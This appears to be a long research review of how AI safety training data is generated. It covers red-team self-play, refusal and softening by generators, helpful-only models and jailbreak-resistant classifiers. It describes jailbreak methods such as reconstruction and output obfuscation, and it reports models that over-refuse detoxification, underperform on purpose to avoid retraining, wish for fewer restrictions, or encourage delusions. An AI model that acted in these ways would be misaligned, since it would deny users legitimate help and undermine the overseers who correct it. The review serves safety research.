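In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to search for each one's particular weaknesses. In an early run, they trained it against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks that had succeeded against each one on the other eight. Some of these attacks failed. The attacker had evidently adapted to individual defenders,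 and the nine models did not all share the same weaknesses, even though they came from one developer. There are no comparable figures for the single-defender runs, so it is unclear how much variety the extra defenders added.

The company then compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The researchers removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it could not test its attacks, and better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red, which could also query the defender, succeeded in far more scenarios than the people did. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that this does not make GPT-Red better than humans in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. The comparison could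 not have revealed such a gap, because the competition supplied the scenarios.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested the result in several ways:

- The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held back the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all tasks in which the model works on software projects. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.
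- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in the competition's scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks in the competition's dataset, after the researchers had corrected one grading error.

Because GPT-Red also supplied the training data, the attacks it wrote for testing cannot expose a weakness it never looks for. The human-written attacks are the best outside check in this list, and the perfect score is encouraging, but people wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. The new model also differs from its predecessors in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment isolates the effect better. Defenders became robust faster and ended up more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than when they trained against a frozen one.

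### Feedback in place of imagination

The criticism of Self-RedTeam and the success of GPT-Red are compatible. The criticism concerns fairly small models that play both roles with one set of parameters. GPT-Red is a far larger model with separate opponents, and it can try an attack many times before submitting it. Of these differences, the repeated trials matter most for shared blind spots, because the defender's responses can lead an attacker to prompts it would rarely write on its own.

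Suppose that an attack works only if it combines three features, and that the attacker includes each of them, independently, in one prompt out of 100. Without feedback, the attacker needs a million prompts on average to produce all three together. If the defender's response shows whether a feature has helped, the attacker can find the first feature in about 100 attempts, keep it, and then find the second and third the same way, which takes about 300 attempts in all. This feedback speeds up the search but doesn't expand the range of features the attacker can produce, so it won't help if the attacker never produces one of the three. And if the response reveals nothing until all three are in place, the attacker still needs a million attempts on average.

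OpenAI tested how much feedback helps an attacker that receives no further training. A helpful-only model attacked another model with a fixed number of queries, made either independently or in sequence with the results of earlier attempts in view. The sequential attacks succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was large. The attacker's parameters were the same in both cases, so the difference came from information about the defender from earlier attempts.

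A close relative of the target may therefore be a useful attacker even if it is a poor generator. A generator has to anticipate where the target is weak, and will guess badly if it has the same gaps, but an attacker can find weaknesses by trying. Training on the results of those attempts helps the attacker further, as OpenAI found when it gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks with the same tools. Both did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

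### Harms that nobody put in the game

Someone has to set an attacker's goal before feedback can show whether the attacker has reached it. Self-RedTeam takes its harms from seeds in WildJailbreak, which is itself a synthetic dataset. GPT-Red receives a goal in every round. In a test on a real vending machine run by an AI system in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red achieved all three objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, but the researchers had chosen them. This kind of self-play searches for attack-form blind spots, which are new ways of obtaining a known harm. It is weak evidence about harms that nobody specified.

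In many of OpenAI's environments, a program checks the outcome, for example whether the defender has revealed a secret number. This avoids relying on a judge that shares the target's blind spots, since the program can detect the number without understanding why it matters. However, Wallace and colleagues note that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases in which the program records a violation that a person might not. A program can also check only for things its author thought of.

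The competition included goals that were not in GPT-Red's training, and GPT-5.6 resisted those attacks too. This may be weaker evidence about unlisted harms than it seems. A model can reject any prompt injection because the instruction came from a web page instead of the user, whatever the attacker's goal, without working out what harm it would do. But when users ask for something harmful, the model has to recognise the harm. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on requests of that kind, using a scoring guide for each targeted violation instead of a program, but Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on them.

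When the judge does not recognise a harm, self-play could even make the target worse. The earlier example was a request for a timetable that isolates an elderly man. If WildGuard labels both the request and the answer harmless, Self-RedTeam's defender gets 2 points for writing the timetable and none for refusing. The reward rules also give the attacker little incentive to write such requests, because it is penalised for changing the label if it disguises a harmful seed so well that WildGuard labels the new prompt harmless. An ordinary gap in the data would leave the target's weakness unchanged, but here each round that included such a request would train the target to help. This follows from the reward rules, and none of these studies tested for it. A developer could test it by removing one harm from the seeds, running the game, and then giving the defender human-written requests for that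 harm.

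## Refusal and softening by safety-tuned generators

Self-play can miss a harm because nobody included it in the game. A safety-tuned generator can also fail to produce an example of a harm that the developer explicitly requested, because its safety training stops it from writing one. In that case, the low factor in the formula is a(x) rather than p(x).

### Four ways to lose an example

Suppose a developer asks a safety-tuned generator for ten requests that someone might send to a chatbot when trying to defraud an elderly relative. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong.

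| What happens | Example | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't write requests for exploiting older people." | A missing example, with the reason |
| Silent omission | Ten requests about fake lottery letters, none about misusing a power of attorney | Ten examples, as ordered |
| Softening | "How do I ask my grandmother for a loan?" or "Help me rob helpless old ladies, ha ha!" | An example with the right label |
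| Refusal saved as data | The refusal from the first row, stored as a harmful request | An example with the right label |

Developers can count open refusals and send the same request to another model. If the generator leaves something out without saying so, it seems to have failed to come up with it, until someone asks for the missing item by name and the generator refuses.

Softening can make a request too mild, like the question about a loan, or too crude, like the request to rob old ladies. The second request is hostile enough, but real fraudsters don't write like that. A target model trained on such caricatures may still help with a polite request to "simplify" a grandmother's bank accounts.

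A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is an error when a model is supposed to write requests, but it is a good answer when the model is writing responses. Models that write responses can also refuse too little. An older Mistral model complied with so many harmful requests that the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025) had too few refusals, so its developers had a Gemma model write 5,200 refusals and redirections.

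### What refusals do to the mix

A generator that refuses severe requests more often than mild ones leaves severe examples underrepresented in the corpus. Refusing a third of all requests at random would make the corpus smaller but keep its contents in proportion. For example, a developer might ask for 1,000 examples at three levels of severity, and the generator might refuse 5% of the mild requests, 40% of the moderate ones and 90% of the severe ones.

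| Severity | Requested | Refusal rate | Written | Share requested | Share written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 5% | 475 | 50% | 70% |
| Moderate | 300 | 40% | 180 | 30% | 27% |
| Severe | 200 | 90% | 20 | 20% | 3% |

The corpus has lost about a third of its examples, but nine-tenths of the severe ones. Asking for more samples does not restore the balance, because the mild, moderate and severe counts all grow by the same factor. Ten times as many requests would yield 4,750, 1,800 and 200 examples respectively, so the severe share would still be 3%. A developer who added only enough samples to bring the corpus to 1,000 examples would have about 30 severe ones.

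A quota for each severity level would fix the shares, but at a 90% refusal rate it would take 2,000 requests to get 200 severe examples. The quota might not fix the coverage. If the generator refuses every severe type 90% of the time, repeated requests should produce examples of each type. If it always refuses 90% of the severe types and always writes the rest, the 2,000 requests would produce 200 examples from only a tenth of the types, and q(x) would be zero for the others.

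### How often generators refuse

Aligned models rarely produce harmful text when asked directly. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) reports a baseline of about 2% of attempts, averaged over four benchmarks. Requests for training data have more varied results. In *ToxiLab* (2024), researchers asked open models for hate speech and for political text aimed at public figures. Each prompt gave the model a role, a list of requirements and a few examples to imitate. The researchers measured what share of the output was valid.

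Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at least 85% of the time on both political content and hate speech. The Llama model of the same size succeeded at least 65% of the time on political content but at most 10% on hate speech. If a developer requested equal amounts of both from it, hate speech would make up at most 13% of the valid examples. A Gemma model refused to write hate speech at all. Rewording the prompts helped little.

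Vicuna, a Llama model with different post-training, succeeded at least 85% of the time on hate speech, while a Llama model of the same size succeeded at most 10% of the time. This suggests that refusal depends more on post-training than on model family, though one pair of models is weak evidence. The researchers attribute much of the failure to safety training, but a model that misunderstood the task or wrote nonsense would also score low.

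A harmless task provides better evidence that refusals rise with severity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) asked nine models to detoxify hate speech, which means rewriting it without the abuse while preserving its meaning. Refusing this request is a mistake, since the user wants less hate speech. Across three English datasets, the models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the texts. An automatic scorer rated the refused texts as more toxic than their dataset's average in 24 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

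Refusals also varied with the subject of the text. Attacks on nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. Swear words seem to have mattered less, because only about a fifth of the refused texts in one dataset contained any. A pipeline with this pattern of refusals will end up with fewer examples of attacks on some groups than on others, even if it prompts for the same number of each.

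Refusal rates also varied greatly by language. A Gemma model refused more than 40% of Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suspect that the models often failed to detect toxicity in Chinese. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that the generator fails to detect the harm, in which case it will also be a poor judge of it.

These rates are not estimates of a(x) for a safety pipeline, because the models were asked to clean up hate speech rather than write it, and all of them received the same short prompt. Im and colleagues used another model, Phi-4, to identify refusals. They also counted answers that did the task but added a moral lecture as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was lower.

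Safety-tuned generators do sometimes write the harmful text a developer needs. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for a benchmark. The harmful prompts are direct requests of 12 to 14 words on subjects such as malware, financial fraud and weapons. A short request contains no harmful information, so a model may write it even though it would refuse to answer it. Long, realistic requests that contain dangerous details are a harder test, and so are the harmful responses developers need to train a classifier to catch such responses.

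### Softening without refusal

A model can soften a great deal of text while rarely refusing. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one three times without asking it to change the tone. It openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 times, or 0.3%.

Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. They used four levels: formal, informal, derogatory and taboo. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 37.9% of the derogatory ones were still derogatory. The taboo sentences fell by 1.7 levels on average, and about half became informal.

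Inconsistent rating could explain only part of this. A sentence at the top of the scale can only move down, but across all sentences, inconsistency alone would have produced about as many moves up as down, and a statistical test firmly rejected this. Whether safety training was the cause is less certain, because Ferrara and colleagues had no comparison model without it, and a model may treat "paraphrase" as a request to write more formally.

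Softening would be harder to notice than refusal in a safety corpus. If the generator in the earlier calculation had softened the 180 severe examples instead of refusing them, the corpus would still have 200 examples labelled severe, but only 20 would deserve the label. A judge might also fail to detect the softening. When Ferrara and colleagues had six open models rate the same sentences, the models' ratings matched the experts' only 35% to 52% of the time. Taboo sentences had fallen by just 0.6 levels according to a Qwen model's own ratings, but by 2.3 according to a Llama model's.

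Models also soften harmful characters by exaggerating them. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that language models played fictional characters steadily less faithfully as the characters ranged from moral paragons to villains. Deceitful and manipulative characters were among the hardest, and the models often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. This would most affect safety data about harms that depend on charm and patience, such as grooming a child or isolating an elderly parent. The researchers began with the hypothesis that safety training causes the decline, but villains may also be harder to write.

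Adding diluted examples to a classifier's training data can be worse than adding none. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on half of the usual data and filled the gap with synthetic examples. They scored each classifier with F1, which penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms. On one dataset, a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, scored 34.6 without synthetic data. Its score fell to 29.3 with examples from GPT-4o and 26.0 with examples from GPT-4.1 nano. Real examples would have raised it to 37.7.

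According to Li and colleagues, aligned models tended to write fluent text that was neutral or only weakly toxic. Training a classifier to label such text as hateful blurs the boundary it draws between hate speech and other text. They offer safety training only as a hypothesis for the poor results. On another dataset, of racist and sexist tweets, examples from the same two models raised the score from 68.1 to 72.6 with one model and 71.8 with the other.

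Refusal does not explain all of the narrowness. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used generators that no longer refused, and these still relied on a small set of insults. One Qwen model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human-written data appeared about 6,000 times.

### Filtering out refusals

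Refusals in the corpus are fairly easy to remove if someone looks for them. But a filter that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite," which *ToxiLab* lists as a generation error, just as HaloGuard's English-language filter missed the refusal in Swahili.

Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, trained a separate classifier to detect refusals. Their dataset pairs toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian with clean versions written by nine open models. To train the classifier, they took ordinary user requests from a public collection and had two other models write both an answer and a polite refusal to each. They then ranked the rewrites that passed this filter by how clean they were and how close they stayed to the original meaning. The ranking also helped catch refusals the classifier missed,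 because "I'm sorry, but I can't rewrite this" has little in common with the original sentence.

The method worked well on average. In German, Spanish and Russian, the three languages with human-written data for comparison, a model trained on 400 synthetic pairs per language did better than one trained on 400 human-written pairs. Several generators were available for each sentence, so if one refused to rewrite it, another could.

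But a refusal filter only works on what the generator has already produced. In the earlier calculation, it would remove any stray refusals and leave the 20 severe examples unchanged. A classifier trained on polite refusals is also unlikely to flag a softened example, because it reads like an ordinary request.

### Does the target fail on what is missing?

A generator that refuses to write a request has usually recognised it as harmful. If the target is a closely related model with similar safety training, it will probably recognise and refuse the same request from a user. The corpus then lacks examples where the target is already fairly safe. A failure of imagination differs mainly in that the model may neither think of the harm nor notice it.

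To calculate the covariance in the severity example, suppose the pipeline asks once for each example, so that U is the refusal rate, and the target helps with 30% of mild requests, 20% of moderate ones and 5% of severe ones. The target then fails on 22% of all requests, and the generator refuses 32.5%. If refusals were unrelated to the target's failures, training would leave a failure rate of 0.22 × 0.325, or about 7%. The rate is instead about 4%, because the generator mostly refuses the severe requests, which the target handles best. The covariance is the difference between these two rates, −0.03.

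This reassuring result depends on the target having already learned to refuse. If the target is a base model that would help with anything, f(x) is 1 everywhere and the covariance is zero. The failure rate after training is then 32.5%, unless training on the other examples generalises. It may well generalise for severe and obvious harms, as it did in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment with narrow safety data.

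A small classifier may not share the generator's knowledge of what is harmful, so it has to learn this from the examples. The BERT classifier that did worse with diluted hate speech is one such case.

Disguised requests can reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose a target refuses a plain request but helps when the same request is written into a screenplay. If the generator refuses to write either version, the corpus lacks the screenplay version, which is the one the target gets wrong. A harm is also easier to recognise when a developer's instructions name it than when a user has reason to hide it.

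A refusal does not always mean that the generator has recognised a harm. The models that refused to clean up hate speech were responding to the content of the text, not to what the user wanted done with it. If a generator avoids a subject such as religion altogether, the corpus loses harmless requests about religion along with harmful ones, and the target model has fewer examples from which to learn the difference.

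### A filter that removes the target's failures

Refusal can also do damage when developers use it to filter prompts. To make sure that every prompt in a corpus is harmful, a developer might send the prompts to current models and keep only those that the models refuse. Suppose a generator has written 1,000 harmful prompts, and the target model refuses 900 of them and helps with the other 100. A developer who filters by the target's own refusals keeps the 900 prompts that the target already handles and discards the 100 that it needs to learn from.

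In the formula, the judge's factor becomes l(x) = 1 − f(x), the extreme case of a judge that shares the target's weaknesses. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that the target helps with one time in ten will usually survive, but the corpus loses the prompts that the target helps with consistently. If the developer uses the same filter to build a safety test, the target will get a nearly perfect score.

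Using other models as the filter helps only if they fail on different prompts. If the developer keeps every prompt that at least one model refuses, the corpus loses only the prompts that all of them fail to refuse. If the developer keeps only the prompts that every model refuses, the corpus loses any prompt that even one of them fails to refuse.

A filter in Moskovskiy and colleagues' detoxification pipeline carries a similar risk. It classed a text as "non-detoxifiable" if the rewrite did not improve the toxicity score enough. Some of those texts may have had no harmless meaning to preserve, but others may have been too difficult for the models, and a better detoxifier would need examples of these difficult texts. For safety prompts, a developer can avoid the problem by checking each prompt against the written policy, having people decide the doubtful cases, and keeping any forbidden request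 that the target model answers.

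## Helpful-only generators

A developer whose generator refuses to write harmful examples can switch to a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones. The developer can make one by post-training a model on examples of helpful answers and leaving out the examples that teach refusal, or by training a finished safety-tuned model further on examples of compliance. Outside researchers, who usually have only the finished version of an open model, can suppress its refusals.

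Developers mostly keep helpful-only models for internal work. To find out how much a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, they need a version that will answer the test questions.

### What a helpful-only generator can repair

In the formula q(x) = p(x) · a(x) · l(x), a helpful-only generator raises a(x), the chance that it writes an example once it has come up with the harm. In the earlier severity example, refusals left only 20 of the 200 severe examples the developer ordered. A helpful-only model that refused 2% of requests at every severity level would write 196 of them, and severe examples would again make up 20% of the corpus.

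Switching to a helpful-only generator does much less to raise p(x), the chance of coming up with the harm. If the pretraining text rarely describes how relatives misuse a power of attorney, the examples of fraud against older people may still all be about fake lottery letters. A helpful-only version of the target comes from the same pretraining run as the target, so it may lack the same ideas. The exception is silent omission, where safety training may cause a model to leave out power-of-attorney abuse that the helpful-only version will include.

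Switching to a helpful-only generator helps a classifier built on a base model more than it helps a safety-tuned chatbot that already refuses plainly harmful requests. The classifier may also need examples of harmful answers.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that guards a chatbot with two classifiers, trained on data from several sources. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. A constitution lists forbidden categories, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry.

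| Data or task | Source |
|---|---|
| Requests covering the constitution's categories | Helpful-only model |
| Harmful and harmless answers to those requests | The same helpful-only model |
| Removal of accidental refusals | A language model with suitable instructions |
| Translations, paraphrases and jailbroken versions | Automatic transformations, some by language models |
| New attacks based on known jailbreak techniques | Helpful-only model |
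| Extra harmless material | Existing pools, with data from outside contractors |

Sharma and colleagues do not name the generator in their description of the pipeline. They did use a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter test questions. They compared its answers to the original and disguised versions of each question, and dropped disguised versions whose meaning had changed too much. The classifiers and the chatbot were all Claude models. The generator probably was too, in which case every model came from the same developer.

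Sharma and colleagues report that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or stray from the topic, and they call it crucial to filter out such text. Automatically generated attacks improved their prototype, but they left these out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. A more willing generator does not solve this labelling problem, which is a case of low l(x).

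Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without harmless examples based on the permitted half of the constitution, keeping the same pool of other harmless text in both cases. Including those examples improved robustness by over 40%, probably because it let the developer lower the threshold above which a classifier blocks a conversation. Suppose that school chemistry questions score up to 0.7 for harmfulness. The developer must set the threshold above 0.7 to let them through, and a harmful request that scores 0.6 gets through as well. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the scores of school questions to 0.3, the threshold can drop to 0.4 and the classifier blocks the harmful request. A generator that refused to write harmless questions about dangerous-sounding subjects would therefore also make the classifier less robust.

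The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use.

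A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was more practical. It blocked 95% of a set of jailbreaks built with techniques absent from its training data, while the chatbot's own safety training blocked 14%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computation by 23.7%. Its errors mostly affected people with legitimate chemistry questions, and it wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult ones.

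Helpful-only models also helped define success in these tests. The researchers collected answers from them, had a model turn the answers into a list of key points, and scored each jailbreak by how many of those points it obtained. If the helpful-only model did not know a dangerous step, the list would probably omit it, and an attacker who extracted that step would get no credit for it. The scores therefore depend partly on the model family, even though the attackers were human.

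The results show that a helpful-only pipeline can produce a strong classifier. The researchers varied the classifier's size, starting model and amount of data, but did not compare the helpful-only generator with a safety-tuned one, so it is unclear how much the choice of generator contributed.

### Attacks that the first version missed

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor system and two kinds of attack that got past the first one. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as a computer program, and asks the chatbot to assemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the chatbot disguises its answer,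 for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so a classifier that checks only the answer may not flag it.

The repair suggests that these failures came from not classifying the question and answer together, though they could also reflect attack-form blind spots in the synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues gave their ordinary input classifier the answer along with the question, without special training for this. Testers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 under the old arrangement. Training on the same kind of data was apparently enough for the classifier to detect some of these attacks when it was given both the question and the answer.

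The numbers are small, though. If the two arrangements were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about one time in four. The two arrangements also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

The final system first runs a lightweight test on the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger check. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to computing costs, and testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours.

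No tester found a universal jailbreak against this system. Participants in the bounty programme for an intermediate version had also found none that gave fully detailed answers, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks using considerable effort and automated tools. The test questions were again about weapons, like the constitution, so they could not have revealed a harm missing from the list.

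### A pipeline for training monitors

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, used a helpful-only generator to train models that flag harmful requests. They made one dataset about chemical harm and one about cyber harm, which covers hacking, online fraud and stalking. They generated the cyber data with a four-stage pipeline.

1. A helpful-only model reads a constitution and writes ten descriptions of users and a list of scenarios, some forbidden and some allowed.
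2. For each combination of user and scenario, it writes 15 short dialogues. In the forbidden ones, the answer complies in detail, so that the classifier can learn what a harmful answer looks like.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 grades each dialogue on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user is trying to deceive someone for money.
4. The pipeline filters the dialogues by these grades, which reduces 53,333 of them to 46,623.

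Martin and Roger say they used a helpful-only model for the first three stages to avoid refusals, but they name Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader in the third stage. Either the grader was a helpful-only version, or the statement applies only to the first two stages.

The instructions limited this dataset more than the generator's willingness to write did. They told the generator to avoid "difficult grey areas" and stick to clear cases, so an ambiguous request, such as one to simplify a grandmother's bank accounts, would probably never appear. If one did, the grader might disagree with the intended label and the filter might remove it. Sticking to clear cases makes labels more reliable, but it excludes the requests that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

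The dataset also had limited variety, with only ten users and at most 400 scenarios. Martin and Roger report 200 scenarios, half of them forbidden, but their stated maximum of 60,000 dialogues requires either 200 of each kind or the use of every scenario in both roles. A harm missing from the scenario list is unlikely to enter the data at the second stage.

The trained classifiers generalised to some extent. Training a Qwen model on the cyber data improved its ability to spot AI agents taking dangerous actions nobody requested by 75% as much as training directly on that task. Less similar training data helped less. The cyber classifier also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though its instructions asked only about cyber attacks. Martin and Roger count this as a failure to follow the prompt, and further training on general instructions largely removed it. The extra flagging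 would be partly good news for a developer worried about harms missing from the data, but chemical harm is fairly easy to recognise, so it is weak evidence that a classifier would catch harms that look innocent.

### Is removing refusal enough?

Pletenev and colleagues ran the closest test of that question. They wanted to train a detoxifier, which requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In earlier work, they had models write neutral versions of human-written toxic sentences, and the results were comparable to those from fully human data. This time they had models write the toxic sentences, and the models kept repeating the same few insults even though the researchers had suppressed their refusals.

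The researchers used five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Cogito lines, with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model neutral sentences and a few examples, and told it to make the sentences toxic while keeping their meaning. Some of the sentences came from ParaDetox, a human-written collection of pairs, and others were negative reviews from a separate dataset. They chose a sampling method to increase variety. They then trained the same small model, BART, on each set of pairs and tested it on human-written ParaDetox sentences. The joint score combines politeness, fluency and preservation of meaning.

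| Source of the toxic sentences | Joint score | Distinct insults in the training data | Distinct insults left in the test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| Models, from ParaDetox sentences | 0.428 to 0.459 | 293 to 367 | 36 to 45 |
| Models, from negative reviews | 0.322 to 0.362 | 326 to 386 | 40 to 49 |

Every generated set did worse than the human one. With ParaDetox sentences, performance dropped by 5% to 11%, which some developers might accept in return for cheap data. When GPT-4.1 compared outputs, it chose the detoxifier trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that were not ties, so the difference was sometimes barely noticeable.

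Pletenev and colleagues blame the narrow vocabulary, but their figures don't support this very well. One set based on reviews contained 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, but scored only 0.338. The review-based sets did badly mainly at preserving meaning, perhaps because adding abuse to a hostile review changes its message. Among the five ParaDetox sets, the number of insults and the joint score were practically uncorrelated. Relying heavily on one word doesn't explain the scores either, since the Qwen model that overused a single swear word produced the second-best of those five sets. Repetition may matter in ways these counts don't measure, such as in the kinds of sentence that contain the insults.

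The experiment shows that a generator can stop refusing and still write worse training data than people do, but it cannot show whether safety training is the cause. Suppressing refusal leaves the rest of post-training in place, including any habit of writing mild or stereotyped abuse. A model that never learned to refuse might write more varied text. The experiment also did not test the same models with their refusals intact, so the benefit of suppression is unknown.

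To separate these effects, someone would have to give one base model several kinds of post-training, have each version write data for the same task, and compare the targets trained on that data. The task would also need to be broader than adding insults to a sentence, because a scam or a plan to isolate an elderly father may contain no rude words.

### Side effects of helpful-only training

Helpful-only models have problems of their own. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two Qwen models, one of them with suppressed refusals. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. It also often expressed regret after complying, as did one of the Qwen models. Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests when explicitly instructed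 to refuse.

Some helpful-only models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. A helpful-only Qwen model called Jinx suggested crimes and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 expressed a wish for fewer restrictions, though this was rarer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, probably as a side effect of its training. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this worse. Helpful-only models may also be easier to corrupt. When OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for giving false information or writing insecure code, the helpful-only version showed the strongest emergent misalignment.

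To look for the cause, the 2026 study trained a Claude model and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same faults appeared. Control runs on the same amount of harmless data did not produce serious misalignment, so the compliance examples seem to have been responsible.

They also started from base models, some of which often refused harmful requests after instruction training on only mathematics. A model can therefore refuse without any refusal training, perhaps because its pretraining text contains conversations with cautious chatbots. This complicates the comparison with a model that "never learned to refuse", since that model may have learned to refuse during pretraining.

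The researchers' main fix was to describe a coherent helpful-only character in a constitution and train models on questions about it, in some cases adding synthetic documents. These models were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were better at following instructions to refuse, while still complying with harmful requests by default. They still agreed with delusional users. The versions trained on synthetic documents also deliberately did badly on arithmetic more often when told that good results would lead to retraining. Helpful-only training therefore need not produce these faults, but a developer has to find and correct them one by one.

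### What these faults would do to the data

None of these studies measured how such faults affect a safety corpus, but two effects seem likely. Remaining refusals would recreate the original gap on a smaller scale. And if regret causes many of the harmful conversations to end with an apology, a classifier may learn to detect the apology rather than the harm.

A generator that keeps complying when told to refuse is also a poor choice for writing the safe responses. *SingGuard* uses an aligned model to write them. A developer who used one helpful-only model for everything might get conversations labelled harmless in which the assistant encourages a delusion. This would hardly matter for a classifier that looks only for chemical weapons, but a chatbot trained on those responses could learn to encourage delusions.

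Removing refusals can also expose a bias. With its refusals suppressed, the Qwen model answered questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, but often with strongly pro-government views. A developer who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the gap had closed.

Misalignment might spread even through examples that look clean, as the tendency to cheat at chess did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. A helpful-only version of the target would be a likely source because the two models are so closely related. However, faults that arise as side effects may transfer more weakly than traits researchers plant deliberately.

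### Who can use a helpful-only model

A helpful-only version of a capable model is almost exactly what attackers want. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as something that in effect turns a model into one without safeguards, and they paid attackers who got even half as much detail as such a model gives. A developer that keeps a helpful-only model has to protect it from theft and limit which employees can use it. The data need protection too. Martin and Roger, for example, asked for harmful answers that were "detailed and step by step". A corpus of such answers about weapons would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders cannot easily check which harms it omits.

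As a result, the strongest helpful-only models are available mainly to their developers and a few associated researchers. Martin did his work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which also supported the study of the helpful-only Claude models. Even that study could not explain why the existing models had such different faults, because the details of their training are not public.

Other researchers can suppress refusals in open models, as Pletenev and colleagues did, or download versions such as Jinx, which was among the most misaligned models in the 2026 study. Their results may therefore underestimate what a carefully trained helpful-only generator could do. Developers could make the comparison by giving a safety-tuned model and its helpful-only counterpart the same instructions. They could then publish the number of harm types each model covers without releasing the text.

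## Generators from other model families and training runs

A helpful-only generator from the target's own family will write examples that a safety-tuned one refuses to write, but those examples draw on much the same ideas. A developer needs examples from a source outside that family to raise p(x) for harms that the whole family misses.

### Four distances from the target

The nearest alternative generator is a model from another pretraining run. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, models from separate runs were much less alike than models from the same run (a correlation of 0.811 instead of 0.984), but the experiment did not test whether such models also generate examples of different harms. A large developer may already own suitable models, often as different sizes in a product line.

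Another developer's model also differs from the target in architecture, post-training and policy. Its omissions can therefore differ from the target's weaknesses for more reasons, but the developer who uses it to generate data controls none of those three things.

When a developer pools data from several generators, a harm is missing only if all of them omit it. But if the total number of draws is fixed, each generator gets fewer. Suppose a developer has 10,000 draws, and generator A writes a certain harm once in 1,000 draws while generator B never does. Giving half the draws to B, instead of all of them to A, raises the chance that this harm is missing from below 0.01% to 0.7%. For a harm that only B writes, at the same rate, the chance falls from 100% to 0.7%. If the harm that only A writes is rarer, appearing once in 10,000 draws, splitting the draws raises the chance that it is missing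 by more, from 37% to 61%.

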